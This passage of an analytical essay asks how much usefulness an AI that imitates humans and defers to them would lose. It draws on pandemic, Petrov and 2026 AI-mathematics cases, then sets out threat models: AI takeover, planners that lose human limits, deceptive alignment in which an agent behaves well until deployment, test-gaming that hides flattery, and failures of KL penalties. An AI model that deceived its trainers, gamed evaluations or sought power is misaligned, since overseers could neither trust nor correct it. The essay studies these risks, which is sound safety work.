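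The time a challenge trial would have saved depends on what else was delaying the vaccines. The large trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines began on 27 July 2020, and Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November. If a challenge trial had shown on 27 July that Pfizer's vaccine worked, that answer would have come 15 weeks earlier. Collecting safety data and manufacturing doses would still have taken time. Challenge trials also need preparation, including a suitable dose of virus, and the British researchers didn't infect their first volunteer until March 2021.

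Those weeks were potentially very valuable. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths across 185 countries in their first year, based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths. That averages 1.2 million a month. Approving the vaccines a month earlier without making more of them would have saved far fewer people than that, because there were few doses in the first months.

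Models that change the start date of vaccination are more relevant to the objection. Epidemiologists estimated that having a vaccine ready and in production within 100 days, an international target for future pandemics, would have averted about 8.3 million deaths if countries had imposed the same restrictions as they actually did. The vaccine would have come roughly seven months sooner, so each month gained would have averted a little over a million deaths on average.

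National estimates of how many deaths earlier COVID-19 vaccination would have prevented vary widely. *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme*, a study of Brazilians over 60, estimates that vaccination saved about 58,000 of them in its first seven months and that an earlier start could have saved another 47,000. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths*, also about Brazil, estimates that starting ten days earlier and vaccinating about 25% faster could have averted some 15,000 deaths in one of the areas it modelled. By contrast, *Assessing the impact of Australia’s mass vaccination campaigns* estimates that vaccinating everyone by the end of July 2021 would have averted only about 440 deaths, or 13% of the total. An earlier Australian campaign would have helped little against the later Omicron wave, partly because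 most older people were already vaccinated by then.

These figures show how much delay can matter, but not that caution about a novel decision caused it. The Brazilian delays were in starting and running a vaccination programme after vaccines existed. The seven months in the global projection include building factories and filling vials as well as testing. Declining to run challenge trials could have added anything from nothing to a few months.

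An AI that faithfully imitated the regulators would have required the same trials. Copies of it could have read the results faster, but Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine 23 days after the company announced its first results, so instant review would have saved only about three weeks there. The copies couldn't have shortened the three weeks between a participant's first and second doses, or made people catch the virus sooner. And if the original regulators would have refused to approve a challenge trial in the spring of 2020, the copies would have refused too.

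### A trial that started in nine days

Doctors treating COVID-19 in early 2020 also faced a new disease, and some acted quickly. RECOVERY, a trial led from Oxford, tested existing drugs on hospital patients. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* notes that the trial began recruiting only nine days after its organisers submitted the protocol, the plan for how it would run. Each consenting patient received, at random, one of four drug treatments or usual care alone.

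Recruitment began on 19 March. By 8 June the trial had enrolled 11,303 patients at 176 hospitals, and on 16 June its leaders announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* reports that the trial compared 2,104 patients assigned the drug with 4,321 who weren't. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those assigned dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of the others, or about one life saved for every eight patients treated. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* gives the rate ratio as 0.64, meaning the death rate was about 36% lower.

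Among patients who needed no oxygen, 17.8% died with dexamethasone and 14.0% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance or to harm from the drug. A doctor who gave it to every patient in March would have saved some of the sickest and perhaps hurt some of the others, without being able to tell whom it helped and whom it hurt. Many doctors did prescribe hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug with influential promoters, without waiting for evidence. Eleven days before the dexamethasone announcement, RECOVERY's leaders reported that hydroxychloroquine didn't work.

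According to the RECOVERY trial's website, Baroness Hallett, the chair of the Covid-19 Inquiry, put the number of lives saved by dexamethasone by March 2021 at 22,000 in the UK and 1 million worldwide. The worldwide figure averages about 110,000 lives a month over the nine months after the announcement. If the trial had taken a month longer to set up, roughly that many more people might have died, assuming nobody else had shown the benefit first. This estimate is crude because deaths came in waves and hospitals took time to adopt the drug.

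RECOVERY is the best counterexample here to the premise that people stall on novel tasks. The disease was new, but the drugs had been in use for years, and hospital staff already knew how to ask for consent, assign treatments at random and count deaths after 28 days. Much of the preparation had also been done in advance. The NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Rapid development of Oxford COVID vaccine and set-up of RECOVERY trial* (2026) reports the inquiry's view that the research infrastructure built by the National Institute for Health and Care Research was critical.

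An imitator of the Oxford team would presumably have launched the trial as they did. An imitator trained on typical clinical researchers would probably have been slower, since launching in nine days was exceptional. Very fast imitators could have cut those nine days to one or two, but they couldn't have increased the number of patients. Most of the 89 days between the first patients and the announcement would have remained, because the trial enrolled about 140 patients a day for 81 days and had to follow each of them for 28 days before the main result was known.

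### The alarm that Petrov didn't pass on

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker near Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer there for Oko, a satellite system built to detect American missile launches. Tension was already high because the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. The system reported one missile and then four more.

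Petrov had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. He later explained that a real first strike would surely have involved far more than five missiles, that ground radar showed nothing, that he didn't trust the new system, and that he had a feeling something was wrong.

Petrov didn't defer to his superiors, though people often tell this as a story about waiting. Deferring would have meant reporting an attack and leaving the decision to them, and he was sure that nobody would have criticised him for it. A system designed to hand unfamiliar decisions to someone senior would have passed on the alarm. We don't know whether that would have led to war, because the leaders above him could also have doubted it. Russia Matters quotes Petrov as saying in 2004 that "foreigners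 tend to exaggerate my heroism".

An imitator would have done what Petrov did only if it had learned from the right person and generalised well, since no earlier shift could have been like that one. Petrov later said that he had a civilian education, whereas his colleagues were career soldiers trained to follow orders, and he thought someone else might well have reported an attack. An imitator trained on all the duty officers might therefore have reported one too.

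Speed would have helped more here than in the other cases. A copy running at a hundred times human speed would have had the equivalent of 25 hours to think during a 15-minute crisis, enough to question the warning system's design and work out what a real attack would look like. It would still have had to wait for radar to confirm or rule out the launches. If it was copying an officer who would have passed on the alarm without much thought, it would only have done the same thing sooner.

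### Rehearsing the decision to act

If an imitator hesitates because its demonstrators do, designers could put the demonstrators through drills and record them taking action. A commander who might face one bombing in a career could handle fifty in simulation. The extra records could also reduce how often the imitator queries the demonstrators.

Authority granted in advance removes the wait for permission, so the imitator has no pause to copy. Since the bombing, the Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service has changed its control room's instructions so that a commander automatically goes to the scene of an incident. In 2017 that would have put someone from the fire service close to the police commander who thought the room was safe enough. The service also has a dedicated phone line to the police duty officer, and control rooms test a shared radio channel three times a day. These are more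 than minor adjustments, since the service's chief called the response that night "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective" in *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*.

The vaccine programme and RECOVERY also benefited from advance arrangements, which settled part of the decision before the hardest moment. Officials committed money to vaccines before they had results, and the hospitals in RECOVERY already belonged to a research network.

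But a drill teaches only what people do in it, and the liaison officer in Manchester was following a plan for a gun attack when he sent the engines away. With more practice of that plan, he might have sent them to Philips Park even faster. The Manchester Arena Inquiry also heard that things had gone wrong in earlier exercises much as they did on the night, and that the services hadn't always fixed the problems. An imitator trained on recordings of those exercises would have learned the mistakes too. Designers would have to remove the failures from the recordings or have the participants repeat the exercise until they got it right.

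Petrov's case shows another danger. An officer who has practised reporting missile attacks in a hundred exercises, all of which simulated a real attack, has no demonstrations of doubting the alarm. Exercises that included false alarms would have been better training, but somebody would have had to think of them beforehand.

General permissions may work better in unforeseen emergencies than detailed plans do. A rule that firefighters may enter whenever police inside say it is safe enough applies to a bomb, a fire or a collapsed roof. It would have worked in Manchester if anyone had asked the police. The rule doesn't help when nobody on the scene understands the danger, as with an unidentified gas. A commander would then have to rely on judgement, and so would an imitator, which has only its demonstrators' judgement to draw on.

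### The cases nobody investigates

Case reports can't show how often waiting does harm, because people choose which cases to report after they know the outcomes. Suppose commanders hold crews back at 1,000 incidents. In 990 of them the wait makes no difference, in five somebody dies whom the crews could have saved, and in five a second explosion hits a building the crews would have been in. The five deaths may lead to inquests and inquiries with thousands of pages of evidence. The five explosions, if they injure nobody, may each get only a line in an incident log. Someone who read only the inquiries would conclude that holding back is always a mistake, although in this example it helped as often as it did harm.

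Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge a decision. One survivor of the Manchester bombing, a retired counter-terrorism officer, immediately worried about a second bomb. If one had killed a dozen firefighters, the inquiry might have asked why their commander had sent them in. Saunders avoided some of this problem by looking at what people knew at the time, including that unprotected police were already working in the room, but he still knew that no second bomb had gone off.

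These cases also cannot isolate the effect of novelty. The fire engines were late because of a misapplied plan, an unanswered phone and poor communication between services, all of which can happen in routine emergencies. The vaccine estimates depend on models of what would have happened otherwise. Petrov's decision is famous because it was right, and he would be remembered very differently if the warning had been genuine. Even so, the public learned of his restraint only in the 1990s, because the Soviet military had kept the incident secret.

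## What AI systems doing new research show

In 2026, several groups gave AI systems unsolved research problems to see how far they would get. They used language models trained by reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so the results don't show how well a faithful imitator would have done. The results do set an upper limit on what an imitator would give up compared with these models, since it can't lose more than the models achieved. They also show how much human attention research takes even when the AI isn't designed to ask for it.

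### Seven hundred manuscripts in a day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. They came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot.

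People did very little while the model worked. The Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That effort used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing.

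The 9% from dividing 372 by 4,000 isn't a success rate, because one family may answer several of the problems, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. The company also released statistics on its attempts. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants it to publish the unsolved problems too, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. Without them, people outside the company can't tell what sort of problem the model fails to solve.

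Some of the claimed results would be major achievements for any mathematician. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) highlights one of these, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard technique's approximation of the best answer is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, has worked towards a proof for as long as he has known her.

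### What people have checked since

OpenAI translated many of the proofs into Lean so that a computer can check them. Infobae reported in late November that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results still depend on arguments no computer has checked.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers, and that the company also revised 14 others. OpenAI says its own audit found the mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts.

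Three withdrawals out of 722 is very few, but the count includes only errors that people have found. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one of them had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

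Even when Lean has correctly checked a proof, people may still need to check that it matches the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean version and found that they don't match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

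Understanding the proofs takes even longer. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans apparently understood almost none of them yet. Moshkovitz told him that the Unique Games paper felt as if its author were on psychedelics, and complained that it named earlier work without explaining how that work helped.

OpenAI made three further claims on 26 October. In one, it says its model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slowly any program must solve certain logic problems. It has published the proof with a Lean version. The experts examining the result include two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, but they have stressed that their involvement doesn't certify it, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. Another claim concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics.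 OpenAI is withholding that 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders can't judge it.

The model worked without asking anyone for help, but its output has created a lot of work for people. If a specialist needs two weeks to understand one main result, understanding all 372 would take one person about 14 years. At three hours each, the model could produce them in 47 days. A system that asked a mathematician ten five-minute questions per result would add less than an hour to those two weeks. The interruptions would matter much more for results that people are willing to use without understanding them, relying on a Lean proof instead.

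### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

Company announcements leave out most of what a fair test would record. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that outsiders rarely learn the cost or how much humans helped. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) takes up this complaint and describes a test that fixes the problems and the budget in advance.

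Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős. He picked the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting among those still open in August 2026. Each would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave five models one attempt at each conjecture. Each attempt could cost up to $300 and last up to 72 hours. The models had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers and no human guidance, and had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

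A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's failed attempts cost more than the rules were meant to allow, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and Epoch used an older model's rates. At Astra's real prices, each attempt that hit the limit cost at least $545. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during this run, but Epoch didn't count it because its real cost was $405.

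Epoch then tried again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once:

| Subject of the conjecture | Outcome | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
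| Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Trees inside networks with many links | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Possible growth rates in a problem about networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved. Most of that money went on failed attempts. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none of them. Two to five failures are weak evidence about any one conjecture, since a model with a one-in-three chance per attempt would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. But if Astra had had that chance on every attempt at all 56, the probability of 172 straight failures would have been about 1 in 10³⁰. Most of them were evidently well out of Astra's reach at those budgets.

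Other efforts got past that limit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running list of results, shows that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. OpenAI's unreleased model may be stronger than Astra, or its methods may have suited the problems better. Having to write in Lean also held Epoch's models back. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier proof by an OpenAI model that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

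### Two conjectures that were wrong

The first problem in the table concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. In 1931, Erdős asked how small the largest number could be in such a set of n numbers. He conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best previous construction brought it down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, with enough numbers in the set, the largest can fall below any positive fraction of 2ⁿ.

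The network problem involves colouring points so that linked points never share a colour. Suppose that any n points in an infinite network need only two colours once a few links are removed, and that the number of links to remove grows extremely slowly with n. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that some such networks would still need infinitely many colours, however slow the growth. Astra proved that three colours always suffice if the growth is slow enough.

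In both cases the people who posed the problem expected the opposite answer. An imitator trained on mathematicians who shared that expectation might have spent most of its effort trying to prove something false. But good mathematicians also look for counterexamples to conjectures they believe, so a faithful imitator would sometimes have done the same.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe Astra's argument about networks as elementary. It removes a few links at a time until two colours are enough, then puts the links back in stages while carefully controlling where the third colour goes. Someone who had thought of this plan could probably have carried it out with existing methods. Adamczewski and Bloom also warn that a small adjustment everyone had missed may solve even a famously hard problem, and that experts need time to judge whether a solution contains an important new idea.

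Something similar happened with a smaller batch of results that OpenAI released in August. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* said that each result solved, or made substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. Experts later told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A new combination of known ideas can still be valuable mathematics. It is also the kind of discovery an imitator could most plausibly make, since language models can sometimes connect facts that no single author knew all of.

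All these models were answering questions that people had given them. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says he often finds it much harder to discover the crucial intermediate statements than to prove them. In OpenAI's October release, the model may have posed some of the questions itself. Several mathematicians suggested this because they doubted that anyone at the company had thought of questions that were so specialised or went against what experts believed. According to Infobae, OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this.

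### Research without a proof checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, the automatic proof checker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, had a similar result.

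Two cases can't establish how often agents fail. The researchers had also already answered these questions themselves, so they may have been slow to see the merits of a different answer. Still, the contrast with mathematics is informative. The agents could check on the computer whether they had made something run, but they had only their own judgement to decide what would count as a convincing answer, and the researchers, who knew the questions best, thought that judgement poor.

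Research on AI alignment includes both sorts of task. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI systems look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure in which a model doesn't behave as its developers want. They also compared the systems' work with ideas from 28 human researchers, though they don't treat this as a direct comparison. A direct one would have to give people and machines the same time, computing power and number of chances to test and revise an idea.

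When a failure can be measured, an automated researcher can look for a fix by trial and error. Suppose a model flatters its users in 40% of test conversations. The automated researcher can try a hundred changes to the model's training and keep whichever one lowers that figure most, without understanding why it works. An imitator of a human researcher might try five changes, chosen with more thought, and then ask a colleague what to do next. The optimising system has a real advantage here, and the imitator's caution could greatly limit what it achieves.

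Caution could also be worthwhile, because the change with the best score may have taught the model to recognise the test conversations and stop flattering people only in those. A careful researcher might stop at a sudden drop to zero and check whether the test still measured flattery. The mismatch between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof was a milder version of this problem, and it arose under the strictest kind of checking.

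Other questions in alignment have no score. Researchers want to know, for example, whether a model that behaves well in every test would still behave well once it could escape detection, or what it would mean for a system to want what its users want. Nobody can grade answers to such questions and train a model on the grades. Human approval could serve as a score, but it would reward answers that people find convincing, and experts disagree about which answers should be convincing.

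The objection to imitation depends heavily on how much of alignment research is conceptual. If optimising systems can't answer the conceptual questions either, an imitator that gets stuck on them does no worse, however valuable an answer would be. Imitation would then fall short only on the measurable tasks, where optimising systems work.

### How often people step in

The laboratories have the most experience of using AI in research, and they have published some of their own figures on how much supervision it takes. Nobody outside the laboratories has checked these figures.

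In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had still needed human intervention.

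An intervention may mean that the agent deferred by asking a question, or that a person noticed a mistake and corrected it unasked. Interventions vary in length, since approving a step takes seconds and rescuing a failing experiment can take an afternoon. The figure also leaves out failed attempts, some of which might have succeeded if a person had stepped in.

Even so, it means that an imitator should be compared with a rival that also needs human help, although people who object to deferential AI often have in mind one that works alone. Suppose that, out of 100 long tasks, the rival needs a person in 55 and the imitator would ask for help in 75. The imitator then interrupts people in 20 more tasks than the rival, rather than 75 more. The difference in usefulness could be even smaller if the imitator asks at the right times, because answering a question before a mistake usually takes less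 time than repairing the mistake afterwards. It could be larger if the imitator asks mainly about the few tasks that matter most.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development work that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People supervise the work that Claude leads. The estimate should be treated with caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they may have the same blind spots as the system they assessed.

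The rise is steep enough that moderate rating errors wouldn't erase it. But a model's share of all work is weak evidence of how much novel work it leads. In a laboratory where 90% of the work is routine, a model could lead 26% of the work without leading anything new. If it led the most original 26% instead, it would already be doing the work that the objection is about. It would be more useful to record how closely each task resembled earlier ones, and to count separately how often the model stopped to ask and how often a person stopped it.

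### What a deferential imitator could have reached

The habit of deferring that an AI inherits from humans should do unusually little harm in mathematics, because a failed proof injures nobody and a mathematician needs nobody's permission to try an idea. Competition can even make people work faster. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own amid rumours of an AI proof, and an AI that imitated them faithfully would have rushed too.

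Mathematicians, however, often give up on a conjecture after a month without progress and turn to a problem more likely to produce a paper. An AI that imitates them would learn to do the same. This would be a poor habit for an AI, because running it for longer costs little and it has no career that depends on publishing. Designers could partly overcome the habit by assigning the problem and starting a fresh copy whenever one gave up, but the copies would repeat any approaches they had in common.

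The skill limit is probably the greater obstacle in mathematics, though how much it matters depends on the problem. Astra's argument about networks used elementary steps, so copies of a good specialist might have found it with enough attempts. They would have been less likely to find the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which experts had sought for many years and couldn't readily follow once they had it.

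The number of attempts that is practical depends on what each one costs. Astra solved the network problem in all six attempts, at an average cost of about $159 per attempt. If an imitator's attempts cost the same and each had a 1-in-100 chance of success, a solution would cost around $16,000, which is modest for an important open problem. At a one-in-a-million chance, it would cost about $159 million. Lean could identify the successful attempt in either case, but an imitator combined with Lean would no longer be a pure imitator. The 2026 results don't show which chance is closer to the truth, because every model in them was trained with reinforcement learning.

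Researchers could narrow this down by giving the same open problems to a model before and after reinforcement learning, with equal budgets and the same checker. Epoch compared only models trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so the four scores of zero are not evidence about the effect of imitation.

Even the model from before reinforcement learning would be an imperfect stand-in for an imitator of mathematicians. It has learned mostly from finished papers, which leave out the months of false starts, abandoned lemmas and blackboard conversations. An imitator trained on a complete record of the work might be much better at finding proofs. It would also have learned when mathematicians set a problem aside, which finished papers almost never record.

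## What safety the imitation buys

People who favour imitation accept that an imitator may drop a promising conjecture or set aside a good flask. In return, they expect it not to do anything much worse than a person would. The argument for this is mostly theoretical, and it is stronger for pure imitators than for systems that start as imitators and are then trained to get a high score.

### A takeover would be a poor imitation

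Cohen and Hutter (*AI Magazine*, November 2025) point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few people who did would then accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would be a bad imitation of a person on both counts. Training an imitator corrects the ways it differs from people, so better training should make this outcome less likely. But better training could make it more likely for a system that pursues a long-term goal, because taking control may be the surest way to achieve that goal.

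The argument covers only extinction. A perfect imitator of the chemist would still cut corners, hide an embarrassing result or start a fire as often as she does.

Nobody has taken total control of humanity, but nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could. The claim about extinction is stronger, since most people want their families and friends to live, but it is still a judgement about human character, because nobody has observed a person with that much power.

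Some plans for imitators would give them that much power. Cohen began *Just Imitate Humans?* by asking whether large numbers of fast imitators could police the world and stop anyone from building dangerous AI. In the discussion, he was fairly sure 7 billion would be enough, about one per person, and thought a thousand might be. He expected real people to stay in charge because they could reward and punish the imitators using almost no resources and control what information they received. He also called this kind of arrangement "a dictator's dream", and another participant worried that running it would corrupt the people in charge.

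Limiting the AI to human skill adds some protection. Cohen and Hutter discuss a worry drawn from a story by Gwern Branwen, in which an AI that imitates human writing comes to treat its own actions as part of a story about an AI taking over the world, and continues the story. They answer that human authors don't know how to take over the world. An AI imitating one would describe a takeover in terms too general to work as a plan. This protection weakens as designers loosen the skill limit, for example by having the system imitate people who have powerful AI assistants.

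### A planner without the human's limits

People plan, so a good imitator of people must do something like planning. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that this could make imitation unsafe, because training should approximate the process behind human decisions well, including the planning, but probably won't copy it exactly. A planner with slightly wrong goals or limits might seek power or resources as a means to its ends. In Krueger's example, the human plans only a certain distance ahead, or stops caring about further success beyond some point, and the AI learns to plan without either limit.

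Suppose the chemist plans about a month ahead and wants new compounds, within reason. An imitator that learned to "plan to make new compounds" without those limits might stockpile reagents for the next century, or try to stop anyone from ever closing the laboratory. In the discussion under Cohen's post, Krueger said he was worried about superhuman planning because planning without human limits is presumably simpler to describe, and learning methods tend to favour simple explanations.

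Cohen replied that the data would rule out such planners almost at once, because the people in the data don't take over the world. If describing the chemist's limits takes 40 extra bits, a learner that halves a model's weight for each extra bit would start out favouring the unlimited planner by about a trillion to one. But if each of her ordinary decisions, such as going home in the evening or sharing her reagents, is ten times as likely under the limited planner, thirteen of them would be enough to make the learner favour the limited planner. Her log would contain that many within days.

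Krueger called this a very good argument but wasn't sure it was decisive. He pictured a neural network that learned in bursts of insight and might discover planning in general before it learned the human restrictions on it. In between there could be a dangerous period when it planned well but not yet as a person would. That would matter mainly if the system could already act on the world, or if training stopped too soon.

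Cohen and Hutter later considered a version of the argument in which the learner infers that some human actions are the best way to achieve a goal. They answer that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee success. An imitator also has to explain all its data, and they think a model in which people act normally in most situations and as perfect optimisers in a few special ones would be "curiously cumbersome".

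This works well where the data show how the two kinds of planner differ. If the chemist has never had the chance to secure a century's supply of reagents, her log doesn't directly show that she would decline. Her other decisions suggest that she would, and an imitator that generalises well would also decline. Krueger also mentions restricting the model so that it cannot plan, but that would presumably make it a poor imitator of people who plan.

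### An agent that behaves until training ends

Evan Hubinger and several co-authors described a different danger in 2019, which they called deceptive alignment. Training changes a neural network's weights a little after each example. Suppose these changes happen to produce an agent inside the network that has its own goal and understands that it is in training. If it predicted the chemist badly, training would change it, so it predicts her perfectly and keeps its goal. Its training record would look exactly like an honest imitator's, but it would begin to pursue its own goal once the laboratory put it to work.

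Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper gives examples only of reinforcement-learning agents, so they had to adapt its argument to imitators. Hubinger, however, believes the argument applies to every kind of training. The 2019 paper claims only that deception might happen, not that it is likely.

They doubt that such an agent would have the beliefs it needs. It would have to understand that it runs on a machine on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how its weights change, and that its outputs afterwards will affect the world. None of this helps it predict the chemist. An agent inside the network could do its whole job while treating each prediction as a separate calculation that ends with the answer. It needs to know a lot about the world to predict her, but it doesn't need to model how its own choices change the world, which it never observes during training.

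That last point is more convincing for a network trained once on a fixed log than for one that keeps learning as it works. An assistant of the kind Cohen proposes acts, watches what happens and sometimes consults the chemist. Its records include its own actions and their results, so it would benefit from learning how its actions affect the laboratory.

Cohen and Hutter also argue that the hidden agent couldn't protect itself. The network must contain a part that works out what the chemist would do. During training, the agent is useful only if it approves that part's answer every time, and in their words, "A rock could do that." Training should therefore gradually replace the agent with a fixed "yes", or put its weights to better use. The agent can't prevent this through its choice of outputs, because in effect it can only approve the answer or refuse, and refusing would make its predictions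 worse.

They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built. The same weights might both predict the chemist and run the agent, so that training couldn't remove one without harming the other. They respond that a network trained to identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists behind recordings will gradually get worse at recognising artists if it then trains only on pictures. They expect the agent's spare abilities to fade in the same way.

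A commenter on Cohen's earlier post had objected that training would put no pressure on a hidden goal to change, because an agent hiding its goal would base its behaviour on a correct guess about what the trainers wanted, whatever the goal was. Cohen thought the agent would still find it hard to preserve any inclination to turn on people later. Training wouldn't reinforce a goal that had no effect on the outputs, so the goal might drift or fade. Neither had experimental evidence from a large imitator showing how quickly that would happen.

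### When the people themselves are unsafe

Both objections concern an imitation that goes wrong, but Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, also worries that a faithful one could be unsafe. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, another participant argued that people are fairly harmless when they have little power over others, but often turn against others, or even humanity as a whole, when they gain it. Wei Dai agreed that people, and therefore imitations of them, may be unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances. He has compared human judgement to a machine-learning system that works well on familiar inputs but may fail badly on others.

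An imitator could face situations that no person has faced. Wei Dai asked Cohen what would happen if a copy that managed other copies developed ambitions to reshape the world, or realised that it was software and panicked. Cohen proposed asking what the real people would do if they were asked to make the same decision. If the designers had chosen well-adjusted people, he didn't expect everyone to end up dead, however strange things became for the copies. He also argued that a small error in copying someone's values wouldn't be disastrous, because complete indifference to human life would be an extreme error.

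Choosing well-adjusted people to imitate is sensible, but the designers can only observe how they behave with ordinary amounts of power. A kind, careful chemist might stay that way while managing a million copies of herself, but nobody has ever been in that position.

Deferring helps with part of this problem. If a copy suspects that it is software and the system can't tell what the chemist would do, the system hands the decision to the real chemist, who has a body, colleagues and time to think. People are often least reliable in unfamiliar situations, so the deferral that makes an imitator less useful may also make it safer. Deferring doesn't help if power has already corrupted the person who answers, and that person also has to know what is going on. In Cohen's scheme, the humans could look back through the system's earlier actions, but he acknowledged that they might have time to review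 only the last hundred or so.

### Keeping an optimiser close to an imitator

Developers use the KL penalty described earlier to try to combine an optimising system's abilities with an imitator's safety. Cohen and colleagues show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* why this may fail when it matters most.

The penalty measures how far the optimising system is from the imitator, but people care about how far it is from the human. Suppose the chemist never opens a certain valve, and her imitator, being slightly unsure, opens it 1% of the time. That is a good imitation, with a KL divergence of only about 0.01 from her behaviour to the imitator's. An optimising system that also opens the valve 1% of the time has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the chemist, because she would never open it.

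Their main result, Theorem 1, concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the human and gives shorter programs more weight. For each model there is a twin that makes the same predictions until some event happens, and from then on predicts whatever actions would earn close to the highest possible score. The twin is longer by

Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)

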